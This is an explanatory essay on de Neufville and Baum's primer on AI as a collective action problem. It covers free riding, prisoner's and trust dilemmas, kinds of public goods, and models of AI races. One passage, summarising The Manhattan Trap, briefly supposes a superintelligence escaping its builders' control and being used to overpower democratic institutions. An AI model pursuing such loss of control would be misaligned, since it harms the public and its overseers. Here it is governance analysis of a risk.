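# De Neufville and Baum on artificial intelligence as a collective action problem

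## The paper, its aims and its reception

De Neufville and Baum's *Collective action on artificial intelligence: A primer and review* appeared in the journal *Technology in Society* in August 2021. It applies social science research on collective action, meaning what several people or organisations bring about together, to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that research concerns failures, such as fishing boats emptying their own fishery, or trade union members paying for wage rises that non-members also enjoy. De Neufville and Baum explain the basic theory to readers who may be new to it and survey earlier writing on cooperation on AI.

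Companies, governments, researchers and users all influence how AI develops, and none of them can determine the outcome alone. Both tasks address the practical question of when the pursuit of their separate interests produces a good result for everyone, and what people can do when it doesn't.

This account of de Neufville and Baum's views is based on the article's abstract and highlights and on two short summaries that de Neufville wrote for a general audience. The steps in between come from standard theory, which is credited to the people who developed it.

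### The authors and the work they built on

Both authors worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank that studies events capable of badly harming or destroying human civilization. Seth Baum founded it in 2011 with Tony Barrett, whom he had met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who study risk. Baum is GCRI's executive director and, according to the institute, has a doctorate in geography, a field he came to from optics and electrical engineering. Robert de Neufville was the institute's director of communications when the article came out. He has since left that post, and in an online profile he describes himself as a newsletter writer and a "superforecaster", a label for people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Most of GCRI's work on AI, as the institute explains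 in *Artificial Intelligence*, is on the social and governance side.

De Neufville says this article builds on two earlier institute papers. In the first, *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) asked how to get AI developers to choose designs that are good for society. He separated extrinsic measures, which are constraints or incentives that outsiders impose on developers, from intrinsic measures, which lead developers to want beneficial designs. Earlier writers had concentrated on extrinsic measures, but Baum thought intrinsic ones were at least as important, partly because people's reaction to a rule can decide whether it works. There was little research on AI developers, so he took his examples from elsewhere. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs mostly succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. Some people believe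 a constitutional ban on flag burning would lead to more burnt flags, because burning one would become a protest against the ban.

Baum and de Neufville wrote the second paper with Barrett and Gary Ackerman, a specialist in security and unconventional weapons. It compares AI with four risks that researchers know better, which GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* lists as biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. The first race to build nuclear weapons suggests what a race to build AI could look like, and the fossil fuel industry's efforts to play down global warming show one course that AI companies could take. The two general lessons that matter most for collective action are that the extreme severity of a risk may not be enough to make anyone act on it, and that efforts to reduce a risk often depend for their success on the support of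 the people who stand to lose from them. The formal publication, Baum, de Neufville and colleagues (2022), *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks*, appeared in April of that year, about eight months after the article that builds on it.

In both papers, the obstacle is motive more than engineering. Baum's 2017 paper deals with the motives of developers as a professional community, and the chapter with those of whole industries and states. The theory of collective action explains how one party's best choice depends on what the others choose, which neither summary spells out.

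### A wide definition

De Neufville and Baum define collective action as the actions of two or more agents that in some way combine to achieve a result. This definition is very broad. It doesn't require that the agents disagree, that anyone has a reason to cheat, or that the result is good. Both a cartel and a team of engineers who train a model together fit it.

A collective action *problem* is, more narrowly, a situation in which agents who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two software companies have AI programs that need to exchange data. Either of two formats would work, and each company gains by using whichever one the other uses. They need collective action, but talking to each other mostly resolves the difficulty. Now suppose the companies sell to the same customers, and thorough safety testing would delay each product by six months.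 Each would like both products to be tested. But each also does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, because it either gains six months on a careful rival or avoids falling six months behind a careless one. If both reason this way, both skip the tests and regret it, and talking to each other is not enough to prevent this.

De Neufville and Baum's definition of collective action varies a little from place to place. In the article's highlights, a collective action situation is one where reaching a goal takes the efforts of two or more agents. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian nonprofit that publishes on AI and its effects on society, de Neufville (2021) uses a definition from public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies political decisions. On that definition, people need collective action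 where outcomes depend on the actions of different people *with different interests*. The added phrase shifts the definition towards the difficult cases. The wider definition in the highlights seems the better guide to the article as a whole, since de Neufville and Baum go on to discuss situations in which interests mostly agree.

The wide version also covers making AI more capable, which a reader worried about AI safety might leave out. De Neufville and Baum hold that this needs collective action, as does making AI safer and more beneficial. That work on capability takes chipmakers, engineers, investors and customers, and the market pays most of them for their part, so nobody has to persuade them to cooperate. Baum had complained in 2017 that the AI field concentrated on capability with little regard for social impacts. Together with the 2021 definition, his complaint suggests that collective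 action on capability starts more or less by itself, while collective action on safety and social benefit does not, though Baum does not put it in those terms. The usual explanation for such a difference is free riding.

### Free riding

Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. The classic account is *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson. Olson argued that if everybody in a group gets the benefit regardless of who contributed, each member has a reason to let others contribute. This challenged the assumption that people with a common interest will act together to pursue it.

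In an invented example, ten AI companies can each pay $3 million towards a shared set of safety tests. Each payment improves the tests enough to be worth $1 million to every company, including those that don't pay. If all ten pay, each receives $10 million in value and is $7 million better off. If only nine pay, they are each $6 million better off, while the tenth gains $9 million without paying. Whatever the others do, a company loses $2 million by paying, because it spends $3 million to get $1 million back. So none of them pays, and each misses the $7 million it would have gained if all had paid.

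Olson thought that free riding gets worse as groups grow. Suppose that a $3 million payment still creates $10 million of value, but that the members divide it equally. With two companies, each payer gets back $5 million and will pay without prompting. With three, it gets back about $3.3 million, which is still just enough. With four, it gets back $2.5 million and stops paying. In general, if a contribution costs *c* and creates a total benefit *B* for *n* members, the group gains whenever *B* is larger than *c*, but the contributor gains only when *B*/*n* is larger than *c*. Free riding harms the group when *c* is between *B*/*n* and *B*, and this range widens as *n* grows.

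Olson's remedy was "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributed. If only the companies that paid could display a safety certificate, and the certificate brought each of them $2.5 million in extra sales, a company would get back $3.5 million for the $3 million it paid. Even the group of ten would then fund its tests.

The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver objected to part of Olson's argument in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993). They argued that the cost of many public goods does not depend on how many people enjoy them, and that a larger group is more likely to contain someone who would find it worthwhile to pay anyway. In the example, one company large enough to gain $4 million from its own payment would pay, and the others would benefit. Marwell and Oliver also pointed out that contributions need not all have the same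 effect. When each one makes the next more valuable, a few early contributors can draw in the rest. Olson's argument is therefore most reliable when members are alike and each contribution adds about the same amount.

Even with those limits, it helps with the first lesson of the chapter on other global risks. A catastrophe that threatens everyone gives the group an enormous reason to act, but any one member's reason is only proportional to the difference that member can make and to its own share of the loss. However severe the catastrophe, that reason may not outweigh what the member would give up by acting.

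Olson also concluded that a minority can get its way against the interest of the majority, because small groups with a lot at stake organise easily and large groups whose members each have little at stake do not. AI has a few leading developers, and their products may affect billions of people. De Neufville does not cite Olson in his summary, but he shares the worry when he writes that AI should serve the public interest rather than the narrow interests of those who develop it. Olson's conclusion describes a tendency at most. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull argued in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that retirees, patients and consumers have all won representation despite being scattered groups.

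### What the authors set out to do

By 2021 there was already what de Neufville and Baum call a "sizable but disparate literature" on collective action and AI. They complain that the people writing it had generally made poor use of the wider social science on the subject. They respond with a primer that supplies the missing theory and a review that collects the scattered writing and uses that theory to sort it. They had a mixed audience in mind. GCRI's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville's summary for the institute's own website, mentions social scientists, computer scientists, policy analysts and government officials.

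The complaint is the nearest thing in the article to a thesis. It is a judgement about a body of writing, and the abstract gives no examples, so it carries less weight than a measured finding would. It is still plausible. De Neufville and Baum also observe in their highlights that writers on AI collective action had concentrated on avoiding catastrophe from advanced AI. Most of the older research developed around far more ordinary matters, and a writer who comes to the subject through catastrophe might well never encounter it. This skew also affects the review, because a survey tends to say most about the topics that already dominate its literature.

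De Neufville lists what AI needs collective action for, which makes it clearer why the theory should matter to someone mainly concerned with AI. People will have to agree on rules and standards. They will have to develop broadly beneficial AI, where a developer might prefer AI that is merely profitable or gives it some other advantage. And they will have to avoid competition or conflict that could lead someone to build or use AI unsafely.

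These problems vary in difficulty. Agreeing on a standard can be as easy as choosing the data format above, if the parties care more about having one standard than about which one it is. It gets harder when a proposed standard would favour one company's existing product. Broadly beneficial AI is difficult from the start, because a developer pays the full cost of a feature that helps the public but gets only part of the benefit, which is Olson's problem again. Unsafe competition adds rivalry, since the companies in the testing example would forgo a shared gain by skipping the tests to get ahead of one another. A remedy that helps companies agree on a standard may therefore do nothing to prevent unsafe competition. De Neufville and Baum add that this should be worked out early because the institutions people set up for today's problems could have lasting effects.

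The article emphasizes the different types of collective action situation, races to develop AI, and solutions through government regulation, private markets and community self-organizing.

### Reception

The article soon received its first notice outside GCRI. On 1 September 2021 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary, which it also included in issue 71 of its newsletter, the *AI Ethics Brief*, and reprinted in its periodic *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. The summary brought the article to readers who do not follow *Technology in Society*, but it was not an independent assessment, since de Neufville wrote it himself and the report reprinted it under his name.

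In December 2025 CrossMigration, an online research database, listed a modest 15 Web of Science citations for the article. Web of Science is a large index of academic journals, but it leaves out much of the writing on AI policy, including many think-tank reports and preprints, so the true figure is probably higher. It is also unclear from the count whether scholars cited the article for a definition, for a point about races, or just to show that the topic exists.

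The idea that AI governance is a collective action problem has caught on, but that is poor evidence of the article's influence, because the idea was in use before 2021 and de Neufville and Baum were reviewing existing literature on it. By 2023 it was evidently common enough for Maas to list it separately in *Advanced AI Governance*, a long survey of the field, alongside descriptions of AI governance as a global public good, a "wicked problem" and a technology race.

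No published critique of the article has been found. This is not very surprising, because De Neufville and Baum mostly explain and classify other people's ideas, and their one real criticism is of a whole literature, with nobody singled out in the abstract. Readers seem to have used the article as a reference work rather than disputed its thesis.

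## Three questions that sort collective action situations

De Neufville and Baum identify three features that affect how hard collective action will be: how far individuals' interests diverge from the group's, what kind of good is at stake, and whether the result depends mainly on a single actor or on what several actors contribute. Game theorists and economists had worked out much of the detail before anyone applied it to AI.

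### Do individual and collective interests diverge?

De Neufville and Baum treat this as the primary distinction. A simple test is to start from the outcome best for the group and see whether any member would gain by departing from it. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between care and haste. In the invented payoffs below, A's number comes first and higher is better.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
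|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the case of the two companies that skip their safety tests. A scores one point more by being hasty than by being careful, whether B is careful (4 against 3) or hasty (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Mutual haste is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game dates to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

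Now suppose that rushing ahead of a careful rival is worth a little less and mutual care a little more.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A is hasty** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a trust dilemma. Each developer does best by doing what the other does, whether that is being careful (4 against 3) or rushing (2 against 0). The two stable outcomes are therefore that both are careful or both rush. Both developers prefer the first, but they may not reach it. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* to A on average, and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is better only when *p* is above two-thirds, so a developer that thought its rival had a 60% chance of being careful would still rush.

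The simple test is misleading here. Neither developer gains by departing from mutual care, so their interests seem to converge, yet both may end up with a payoff of 2. Under a standard definition, a collective action problem exists only if each party does better by defecting whatever the others do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) loosen this definition to require only that defecting looks better given what each party expects the others to do. The trust dilemma therefore counts as a collective action problem.

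Reassurance works only in the trust dilemma, where evidence that B will be careful can raise *p* above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, haste scores one point more than care at every value of *p*, so A could be certain of B's good intentions and still rush. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, so it treats building enough mutual confidence as the main challenge.

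Coordination problems are even easier. De Neufville and Baum give the example of establishing common platforms for AI. Suppose A and B each own a platform, and their products are useful only if both run on the same one.

| | B uses A's platform | B uses B's platform |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's platform** | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's platform** | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

Both matching outcomes are stable. The owners disagree about which is better, but each would much rather join the other's platform than use its own alone, so once they agree on a platform, neither gains by switching. Unlike the hasty developer in the trust dilemma, neither has a safe option to fall back on.

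Changing a single payoff can turn one of these games into another. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) fixes the payoffs at 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, and raises the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 1 to 5. The trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma when that payoff reaches 3. The two developers' game changes in the same way if the prize for rushing past a careful rival rises from 3 to 5.

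Askell and colleagues list five factors that help companies cooperate, and four of them correspond to cells of the payoff table: large gains from mutual cooperation, small losses from cooperating alone, small gains from exploiting a cooperator, and large losses from mutual defection. The fifth is trust, and the other four can make up for a shortage of it. If the careful developer in the trust dilemma got 1 instead of 0 when its rival rushed, it would need to be only half sure that the rival would be careful, instead of two-thirds sure. Cutting the payoff for mutual rushing from 2 to 1 would have the same effect.

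It is sometimes unclear whether developers face a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1. Game theorists call this Deadlock, because each developer prefers to rush and the pair is better off when both do. But rushing also carries a risk of losing everything, which builds up over the race. Two safe developers can expect 59 points each over the race, and two unsafe ones 68 if nothing goes wrong. If the risk exceeds about 13%, both can expect to do better by being safe. Two people who agree on every payoff could therefore disagree about whether the developers have a problem to solve, if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%.

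These sums also include only the developers. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it but mostly good for their customers. "Collective" therefore has to refer to a specified group, and the answer for a case can change when that group is widened from two companies to the public.

### Is the good excludable, and is it rivalrous?

A good is excludable if a supplier can withhold it from people who do not pay or qualify. It is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. The combinations of these two properties give four kinds of good. The international examples in the table come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues.

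| Kind of good | Excludable? | Rivalrous? | International example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | Yes | A cross-border oil reserve | An hour on a particular AI chip |
| Club | Yes | No | A satellite network | A model that customers pay to use online |
| Common | No | Yes | Ocean fish stocks | Volunteers' time for reading bug reports, which AI tools can produce in bulk |
| Public | No | No | A stable climate | A published method for testing models |

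De Neufville and Baum say that individual and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous (a club good). Free riding is not a problem because the supplier can limit use to people who have "in some sense" paid, and users do not compete for the good because the supply does not run out.

The claim is right about getting such goods built. Suppose a model costs $50 million to train and almost nothing to offer to one more customer, and a hundred companies would each gain $1 million from it. At a fee of $800,000 they all subscribe, the developer takes in $80 million, and everyone involved is better off. But if another hundred small companies would gain only $300,000 each, they stay away at that price, and $30 million of possible benefit is lost even though serving them would cost almost nothing. Economists more often treat private goods as the easy case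 because the price of an extra unit at least reflects a real cost.

The claim is also about suppliers and users, but AI products affect other people too. Askell and colleagues discuss facial recognition. Microsoft warned that customers could use this technology to violate privacy or suppress political speech. A company can sell such a system as a club good to satisfied customers while the people in front of the cameras have no say. Excludability lets the seller refuse a dangerous customer but gives it no particular reason to do so.

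A model can also change from one kind of good to another. It is a club good while its developer offers it through an online interface. If the developer then publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The model is still non-rivalrous but no longer excludable, so it has become a public good. In the example, the small companies can now use it, and total benefits rise from $100 million to $130 million, leaving aside the cost of running it. The developer loses its fees, and with them much of its reason to spend $50 million on the next model, unless it earns money another way, such as by selling support. It also can't take the copies back or cut off someone who misuses the model. The chips that run the model remain private goods, so even the original interface is non-rivalrous only while there are chips to spare.

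Blomquist and colleagues apply the same scheme to AI safety. They argue that markets may supply too little of it because companies can free ride on one another's safety measures. A powerful state might still provide some safety alone. Suppose a $10 billion testing programme would cut the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. A large country that would lose $1 trillion in the disaster gains $20 billion on average from the programme, so it has reason to pay for all of it. A country that would lose $100 billion gains only $2 billion, so it has no reason to fund the programme alone. Following Olson, Blomquist and colleagues call actors in the large country's position a "privileged group". They suggest that a great power could set safety standards mainly for its own purposes and still benefit everyone, though acting alone could also provoke its rivals to race. The great power would also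 tend to stop spending once further tests cost it more than they saved it, even if other countries still had a lot to gain.

Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge a weak point in their argument. Some safety work also makes AI more capable, and some requires capable AI to begin with, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". Better methods for seeing how a model works inside could improve oversight but also help someone build a riskier system. A state that fears its competitors may keep such methods secret, which makes them excludable after all. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work can be separated fairly cleanly from capability, including incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content. They consider alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, hard to separate.

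"AI safety" covers several kinds of good. A low risk of catastrophe is a public good, a secret safety technique is closer to a club good, and the time of the few people able to develop it is a private good. An argument that the market will undersupply the public good does not necessarily apply to the other two.

### Does the result hinge on one actor or on several?

The standard theory here comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Most earlier work treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution determines the amount, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest does.

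The economist Scott Barrett later applied similar categories to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary on climate negotiations, has an example of each. One country could deflect an asteroid for all the others. Smallpox would still exist if a single country had failed to eliminate it. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. Climate change depends on the total emissions of all countries.

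To see the difference, suppose three AI companies put 9, 6 and 2 units of effort into safety.

| Rule | Result | Where one more unit helps |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 9 | Only at the company with 9 |
| Weakest link | 2 | Only at the company with 2 |
| Summed efforts | 17 | At any of the three |

Under summed efforts, the extra unit should come from whichever company can supply it most cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, the leading company wastes seven of its nine units and would do more good by helping the laggard. If it could transfer four units to the laggard, the efforts would be 5, 6 and 6. The sum would still be 17, but the weakest link would rise from 2 to 5 and the best shot would fall from 9 to 6. Spreading safety expertise therefore helps under the weakest-link rule, makes no difference under summed efforts and does harm under the best-shot rule.

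The rules also change people's incentives. Hirshleifer showed that undersupply tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule, and worse under the best-shot rule, than when efforts are summed. Nobody can free-ride when the smallest effort sets the result, because anyone who slacks off reduces their own benefit too. When only the largest effort counts, everyone would like someone else to make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for the predicted pattern when subjects took turns. Subjects made some progress towards the ideal even when they had to choose simultaneously.

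This is perhaps too encouraging about weakest links. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer security and noted that a weakest-link game has a range of stable outcomes, from no effort at all up to a maximum set by the least motivated party. If everyone else does nothing, no party has a reason to act, as in a trust dilemma with more players. Varian also found that if effort is harder for some parties than for others, adding parties makes a system more reliable when efforts are summed but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very hard. So if one careless developer could cause a disaster, each new developer able to build a dangerous system makes matters worse.

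Sources disagree about whether best shots will be adequately supplied. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* says that somebody would pay to deflect the asteroid, since it would be worth a single country's while to do it alone. In a review of Barrett's book, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) objected that such goods still tend to be undersupplied, because leaders would rather leave the bill to another country that can afford it. Both can be right, because incentives differ from case to case. The threat of extinction is reason enough for a rich country not to rely on others to act. But a company that could make an expensive discovery in AI safety would capture only a little of the benefit, so Anomaly's worry seems more relevant there.

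Researchers have since applied the rules to AI. Blomquist and colleagues put breakthroughs in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system behaves, under best shot. They put basic safety monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI under weakest link, and the joint development of assessment standards under summed efforts. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, likewise treated the technical problem of making superintelligence safe, considered in isolation, as a single best effort. He also used another of Barrett's categories, "mutual restraint", for goods that countries provide by not doing something. His example was governments refraining from seizing the benefits of superintelligence for themselves, which a single laboratory can't do on everyone's behalf.

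### Cases that mix types or change type

The main objection to this sorting is that real cases seldom fit a single type. Varian says that many systems mix his three rules, and Anomaly says that pure public goods are quite rare. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) studies intermediate "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, for which the smallest or largest contribution, respectively, matters most but the others also count. A new safety technique, for example, can combine several types. Inventing it is a best-shot problem because it takes one good laboratory. Getting everyone to use it is a weakest-link problem if a single unprotected system could do serious damage. If the technique slows a company's products down, whether the company wants to use it depends on which of the payoff tables it faces.

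A situation can also change type while people are dealing with it. When countries must jointly stay below a dangerous climate threshold and everyone knows where it is, a large emitter that expects the others to do their part has good reason to do its own, because its contribution may prevent the catastrophe. But *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* cites work by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showing that uncertainty about the threshold can turn this coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Each cut in emissions then only slightly lowers the odds of disaster, and may not be worth its cost to the country making it. AI developers who do not know how much testing is enough could be in the same position.

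Change can also go the other way, sometimes deliberately. *Earth stewardship* gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which succeeded partly by threatening to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Repetition can also help. If the two developers in the first table expect to meet again, each can threaten to be hasty in every later round if the other is hasty once. With those payoffs, the threat is enough to sustain mutual care when the chance of another round is at least one in three. The threat doesn't work in a race that somebody wins outright, because there is no next round.

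The objection is a good reason not to label "AI safety" as a whole, but it is much weaker against classifying the parts of a problem one at a time, and the right remedy can depend on classifying a part correctly. Varian's analysis of legal liability shows this. Suppose two companies run a system together, and the law makes one compensate the other in full for any failure. The compensated company then has no reason to make an effort. Under summed efforts, this does no harm in Varian's model if the company that pays can prevent failures more cheaply, because the cheapest arrangement has that company do all the work anyway. Under the weakest-link rule, the idle company becomes the weak link and the system fails. Varian concludes that courts need a negligence rule in the weakest-link case, which sets a standard of care for both companies and holds a company liable only if it falls short.

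## When an AI race is dangerous

In an AI race, developers or states each try to be first to build or field a technology. De Neufville and Baum think competition might bring socially beneficial AI sooner, so they do not consider races always bad. They argue that a race could be dangerous if the competitors' interest in speed diverges from the collective interest in safety. Two companies racing to release a better translation program have little to gain from recklessness, because a bad program mostly hurts its own maker by driving away customers. The interests diverge when haste helps a developer win and much of the harm from an accident falls on other people.

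The claim is hard to dispute when stated this generally. People disagree about how often real races meet the condition, and most work on that question consists of simple mathematical models.

### Near-term and long-term races

De Neufville and Baum reviewed literature on near-term races to develop military applications and long-term races to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI would do most work that now takes human thought, and superintelligence would far exceed human abilities. In the near term, companies also race for customers and staff.

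A near-term race seldom has a permanent winner. A company that loses customers to a hasty rival this year can win them back next year. When rivals expect to compete again, the threat of retaliation can keep them careful. Many people expect the winner of a long-term race to gain a permanent lead, which would remove that threat.

De Neufville and Baum say that near-term races could affect the long-term development of AI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show one way this could happen. In their model, two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game. Until then, the countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have.

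Suppose that accelerating past a careful rival gains a country 10 points if AGI arrives this round, after subtracting the added risk. If AGI does not arrive, the country loses 1 point by accelerating, perhaps because rushed products fail. If the chance of arrival is 5%, the expected gain is 0.5 points and the expected loss is 0.95, so the country stays careful. If the chance is 20%, the expected gain is 2 points and the expected loss is 0.8, so it accelerates. A country can therefore abandon restraint because it comes to believe AGI is close, even if nothing else changes. And if rushed products sell *better* than careful ones, the near-term race gives countries a reason to accelerate even when AGI seems far off.

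Suspicion about today's military AI can also carry over to more powerful systems. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's defensive investment as a threat and responds with more of its own. They quote the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying of military AI that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. A government that puts speed first with today's weapons may find it hard to stop doing so with more powerful systems.

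Some experimental evidence suggests that habits form early. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players' unsafe choices depended on how earlier rounds had gone and whether they were behind. Their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict those choices once the researchers controlled for these factors. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a laboratory game, so they are only suggestive about governments.

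### The argument that racing leads to disaster

The usual argument has three premises: finishing first brings much greater rewards than finishing second, taking care slows development, and an accident would harm everyone. A developer that slows down then lowers its chance of finishing first but removes only part of the danger, because a rival may cause an accident anyway.

Nobody would need to hurry if being first brought little reward, and a developer could be careful and still win if care took no extra time. Shared harm makes one developer's gamble a problem for everyone, although people may gamble even when the harm isn't shared. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game much like the one in the *Falling Behind* experiment, in which a safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. The accumulated risk can harm only the winner. Players in the *Falling Behind*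 experiment also faced a private risk, and they kept making unsafe choices even when it was substantial.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

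If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each sets its safety level at the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1 (complete safety). With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, both teams are completely safe. With five teams, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity then cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. In this case, more teams and more enmity raise the risk, while a higher maximum capability lowers it because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

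In the model, a team cannot consider a disaster worse than a hated rival's victory. This assumption suits a commercial failure better than human extinction, and several later results depend on changing it.

### Is there a prize for being first?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that being first brings little advantage in the contest between the United States and China. The space race had a finish line on the Moon, they say, but military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities. A country that speeds up its AI development may also speed up its rival's, because knowledge spreads. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Companies can also train their models on the outputs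 of another company's model. Anthropic has documented that three Chinese developers used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last. A few countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because the factories and skills required are hard to copy. An AI that could improve itself might also extend a lead, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. A lasting military victory would mean using a temporary lead to conquer or disable the other country, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that people mean this by "winning the race".

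This is a good reply to anyone who says that the United States must win no matter what. It is weaker evidence that the competition is safe. Governments may neglect safety to win a prize that turns out to be small, and Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that talk of a race can create one. In the models, leaks mostly shrink the gap between winning and losing, which makes restraint easier but doesn't guarantee it.

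### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

A simplified example, not taken from any paper, shows how much can depend on the severity of a catastrophe. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. A state that races always beats one that pauses, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. If the winner raced, the chance of catastrophe is 15%.

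| A state's average payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| **It races** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If its rival races, a state always does better by racing too, because the risk is 15% either way and racing gives it an even chance of winning. If its rival pauses, racing is better only when *C* is below about 2.33, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma below that value and a trust dilemma above it. A mutual pause is worth 0.5 to the state, while racing as the rival pauses is worth 0.55 if *C* is 2 and only 0.10 if *C* is 5. In a trust dilemma, pausing is the better choice if the rival is likely enough to pause too, which means a chance of about 52% if *C* is 5 and 27% if *C* is 10.

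The risk matters as much as the cost, *C*. If racing carried a 5% risk, *C* would have to exceed 9 before the race stopped being a prisoner's dilemma.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues for the trust dilemma from assumptions that supporters of a race already make. These supporters believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this. If so, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. The state that built the system would also be in danger if it lost control of it, since the system could defeat any army. Gaining such a large advantage would require very fast progress, because rivals could otherwise keep up. That would leave little time to develop controls. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

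Fear of catastrophe is not enough to stop the race. In the paper's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Because it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. Given the same 10% risk, it would hold back only if it put the chance of China building it below 10%.

The argument works well against people who expect a decisive advantage. It is weaker against those who expect a large but ordinary lead, which might be valuable enough to tempt a state but too mild a threat to deter it. Arbel and Tokson think even that lead would be temporary. If they are wrong, a prisoner's dilemma seems most likely in this middle case.

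*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite side, modeling the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while the other races always loses. The paper's justification, which may describe how some officials think, is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a more distant one. But a catastrophe does not lower either country's security in this formula, so the model can't show that racing is worth the risk.

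In Abraham and colleagues' model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating past a careful rival exceeds the shared harm from the added risk. Otherwise, it is a coordination game with a safe and an unsafe equilibrium. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

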